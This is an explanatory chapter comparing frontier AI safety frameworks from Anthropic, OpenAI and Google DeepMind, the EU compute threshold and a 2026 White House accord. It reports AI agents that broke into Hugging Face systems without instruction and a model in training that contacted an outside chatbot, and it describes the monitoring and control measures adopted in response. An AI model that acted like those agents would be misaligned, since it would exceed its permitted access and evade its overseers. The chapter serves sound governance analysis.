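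OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical risk based on what a model can do. A model reaches the High level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement.

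The company then needs to test whether a model has reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The plans scored an average of 25% without the model and 63% with it. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. The groups were small, and the test measured the danger only indirectly, because having a good plan is far from having a weapon.

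Those safeguards belonged to a level that Anthropic calls ASL-3. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, summarises the 2024 policy in its entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under that policy, a model requires ASL-3 safeguards if it can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous conversations and stronger protection for the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters.

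Even then, somebody has to decide how strict the filters should be. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of them are dangerous. A strict filter blocks 95 of the 100 but also 0.5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000 conversations, many of them with biology students and doctors. A looser filter wrongly blocks only 10,000 but misses 20 dangerous ones instead of five. Requiring "effective filters" once a model reaches a threshold doesn't settle this choice, just as "be fair" doesn't settle the employer's cut-off.

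### Three company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first three.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
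| Version described here | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber-attacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber-attacks; manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |
| Main evidence | Risk reports | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Early-warning tests and safety cases |
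| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

OpenAI's framework is the closest to a set of risk tiers. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Staff write a capabilities report and a safeguards report for the model, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, reviews both and advises the company's leaders. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

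Google DeepMind defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It runs tests that should give a warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a level, staff write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before the company can release the model widely, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

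Anthropic now relies less on fixed thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a roadmap of planned safety work, regular risk reports and rules for choosing outside reviewers. It also separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic promises to do on its own.

None of these frameworks would stop the employer from using a CV tool that rejected most suitable women. They are designed to prevent catastrophes, and a model far below every threshold can still be bad at judging trainees. Protecting against both kinds of harm also requires rules for how models are used.

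### How the companies have changed their promises

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 in February as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. In this version, the company replaced its promise with a much more conditional commitment. It argued mainly that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful rivals continued.

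That argument is reasonable, but the rivals already existed in 2023, and the promise was valuable largely because Anthropic made it regardless of them. The new version is stricter in other ways. It requires regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to criticise than an announcement of which level a model has reached.

Anthropic had also changed its policy in May 2025, about a week before it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the safeguards so that they no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights. Perhaps no company could have met the earlier standard, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is correcting an unrealistic rule or weakening a rule just before it has to comply.

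OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks in April 2025 because it thought the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He recalled that the framework's first version had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months after OpenAI's change. Both companies aimed to prevent severe harm, but they disagreed about whether that included manipulation.

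*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the same OpenAI revision allowed the company to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. But the revision also gave more attention to models that misbehave inside the company, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a forum for AI safety researchers, called a clear improvement. The critique still concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

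Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In April 2026 the company introduced *tracked capability levels* in some areas, alongside its critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier risk, welcomes the tracked levels and a stricter security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and the outside accountability limited.

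### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act also has a tier for models, but the boundary is a number. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities high enough to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimals. For many language models, engineers can estimate the total with a simple formula:

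training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it is 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. A developer can calculate this before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

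A developer above the line must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as writing technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. The CV tool's provider could use that information to meet its own duties for a high-risk system.

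Training compute is only a proxy for danger. The two models in the example would probably have very similar abilities, but only one has the heavier duties. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2027, which is below the threshold. The threshold is easy to check, but it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. To reduce these errors, the Act lets the European Commission apply the heavier duties to models below the threshold and update the threshold itself. It also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

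A company's own threshold, such as "meaningful help to a novice", describes the actual danger, but two teams could run the same tests and disagree about whether a model had reached it.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full hacking skills, according to its paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. An independent investigation by METR, reported in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a policy that applied only to released models would not have covered that model.

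The Preparedness Framework then in force dealt with misbehaving models inside the company, but it required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, applied to released models and "in some cases" to internal use where a model might get around human oversight. Neither document clearly covered a model under test in a research environment.

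In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use and training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The research model was among those it missed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company missed it because it had underestimated what the model could do.

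A capability threshold can trigger safeguards only after a company recognises that a model has the ability, and the company may learn this from the accident that the safeguards should have prevented. One remedy is to apply basic safeguards to every advanced model and relax them only after tests show that doing so is safe. This costs more, because the company will also be safeguarding many models that turn out to be harmless.

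### A threshold that led to a pause

OpenAI's framework had a clearer effect a few weeks later. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model in development that had played no part in the break-in. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

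OpenAI had committed in its own policy to pause development at the Critical level until it had worked out further safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. It stopped the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI has since released Astra with stronger safeguards.

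Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The pause is some of the best evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does, since OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. But the Hugging Face break-in had just embarrassed the company, so it might have slowed down anyway. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, although it had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were enough to end the pause.

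### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in August that it would extend its framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

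| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | Tests of the model's behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | The same kinds of test and filter, plus investigations of misuse |

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. Once staff can use the model, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's messages and source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether people can monitor it effectively. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

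OpenAI has also begun working towards safety cases for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants.

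Some of the new requirements are specific enough to check. Automated monitors now examine the riskiest work, using roughly 20% as much computing as the work itself. In August OpenAI decided that staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. A model in training got limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The limit for the most serious alerts is 30 minutes. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the total delay still depends on how quickly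 people decide to give that order.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. Unlike readers of a policy, they can check whether OpenAI follows its procedures. The strength of OpenAI's own staff is harder to judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

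### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

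The Accord was already more specific than the Dumfries House Principles because it named kinds of oversight that a company either has or lacks. But it had no dates until officials agreed a timetable with the companies at a meeting on 3 December. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the details.

| September's pledge | What the companies agreed in December | What remains open |
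|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Form a safety team and announce a process for controls by 31 December; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is |
| Outside audits | Hire an external auditor by 31 December | What the auditor may see, and whether anyone else reads the findings |
| Board oversight | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

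The controls should monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and ensure that the models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That phrase appears to be a response to the summer's break-ins. The process resembles the one Elizabeth Seger described, in which a broad principle is a starting point for later work. It has taken only about two months so far.

By January, outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not be able to tell whether the auditor is any good. A company could appoint a friendly firm, limit it to a few models and still meet the deadline. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the Accord has no penalties, so a company that missed the deadline would escape formal punishment. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that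 the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

Supporters of thresholds argue that a company should decide how it will respond to a dangerous ability before it has a valuable model to lose. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on a model, each month of delay costs $200 million, and a test of the model's knowledge of biological weapons gives a worrying but unclear result. If executives have not discussed their response before, they will be tempted to find fault with the test. If they had published a threshold a year earlier, they would have to explain any decision to ignore it. Holden Karnofsky, who promoted such "if-then commitments" in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, added that people who disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on how to respond if they do.

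The British government made a similar case in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published before its 2023 summit on AI safety. It recommended that companies set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one and be ready to pause if those safeguards aren't in place. OpenAI's pause over Astra roughly followed this pattern.

Critics object that the companies set the thresholds, run the tests and revise the policies themselves. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the French organisation SaferAI, recommends that AI developers adopt methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and do most of the risk management work before the final training run. Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened commitments in their policies as their models became more capable and competition grew, which supports the critics' objection. A company can change its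 thresholds when it chooses, as Google could with its pledge on weapons.

Publicity is a partial check. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest law, so legal duties alone don't produce a convincing safety programme. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and rewards openness, so a careful company that published little might get a worse grade than it deserved.

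Since January 2026, a Californian law has made some of these promises enforceable. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also covers catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. But a company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, and the law doesn't set how much the framework has to promise.

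Companies argue that none of them can hold to a strict threshold alone. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, which would also bind its rivals. It has also proposed that leading developers agree on shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company suggested using a model's skill at predicting text as one common measure of progress, since every developer could calculate it. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.
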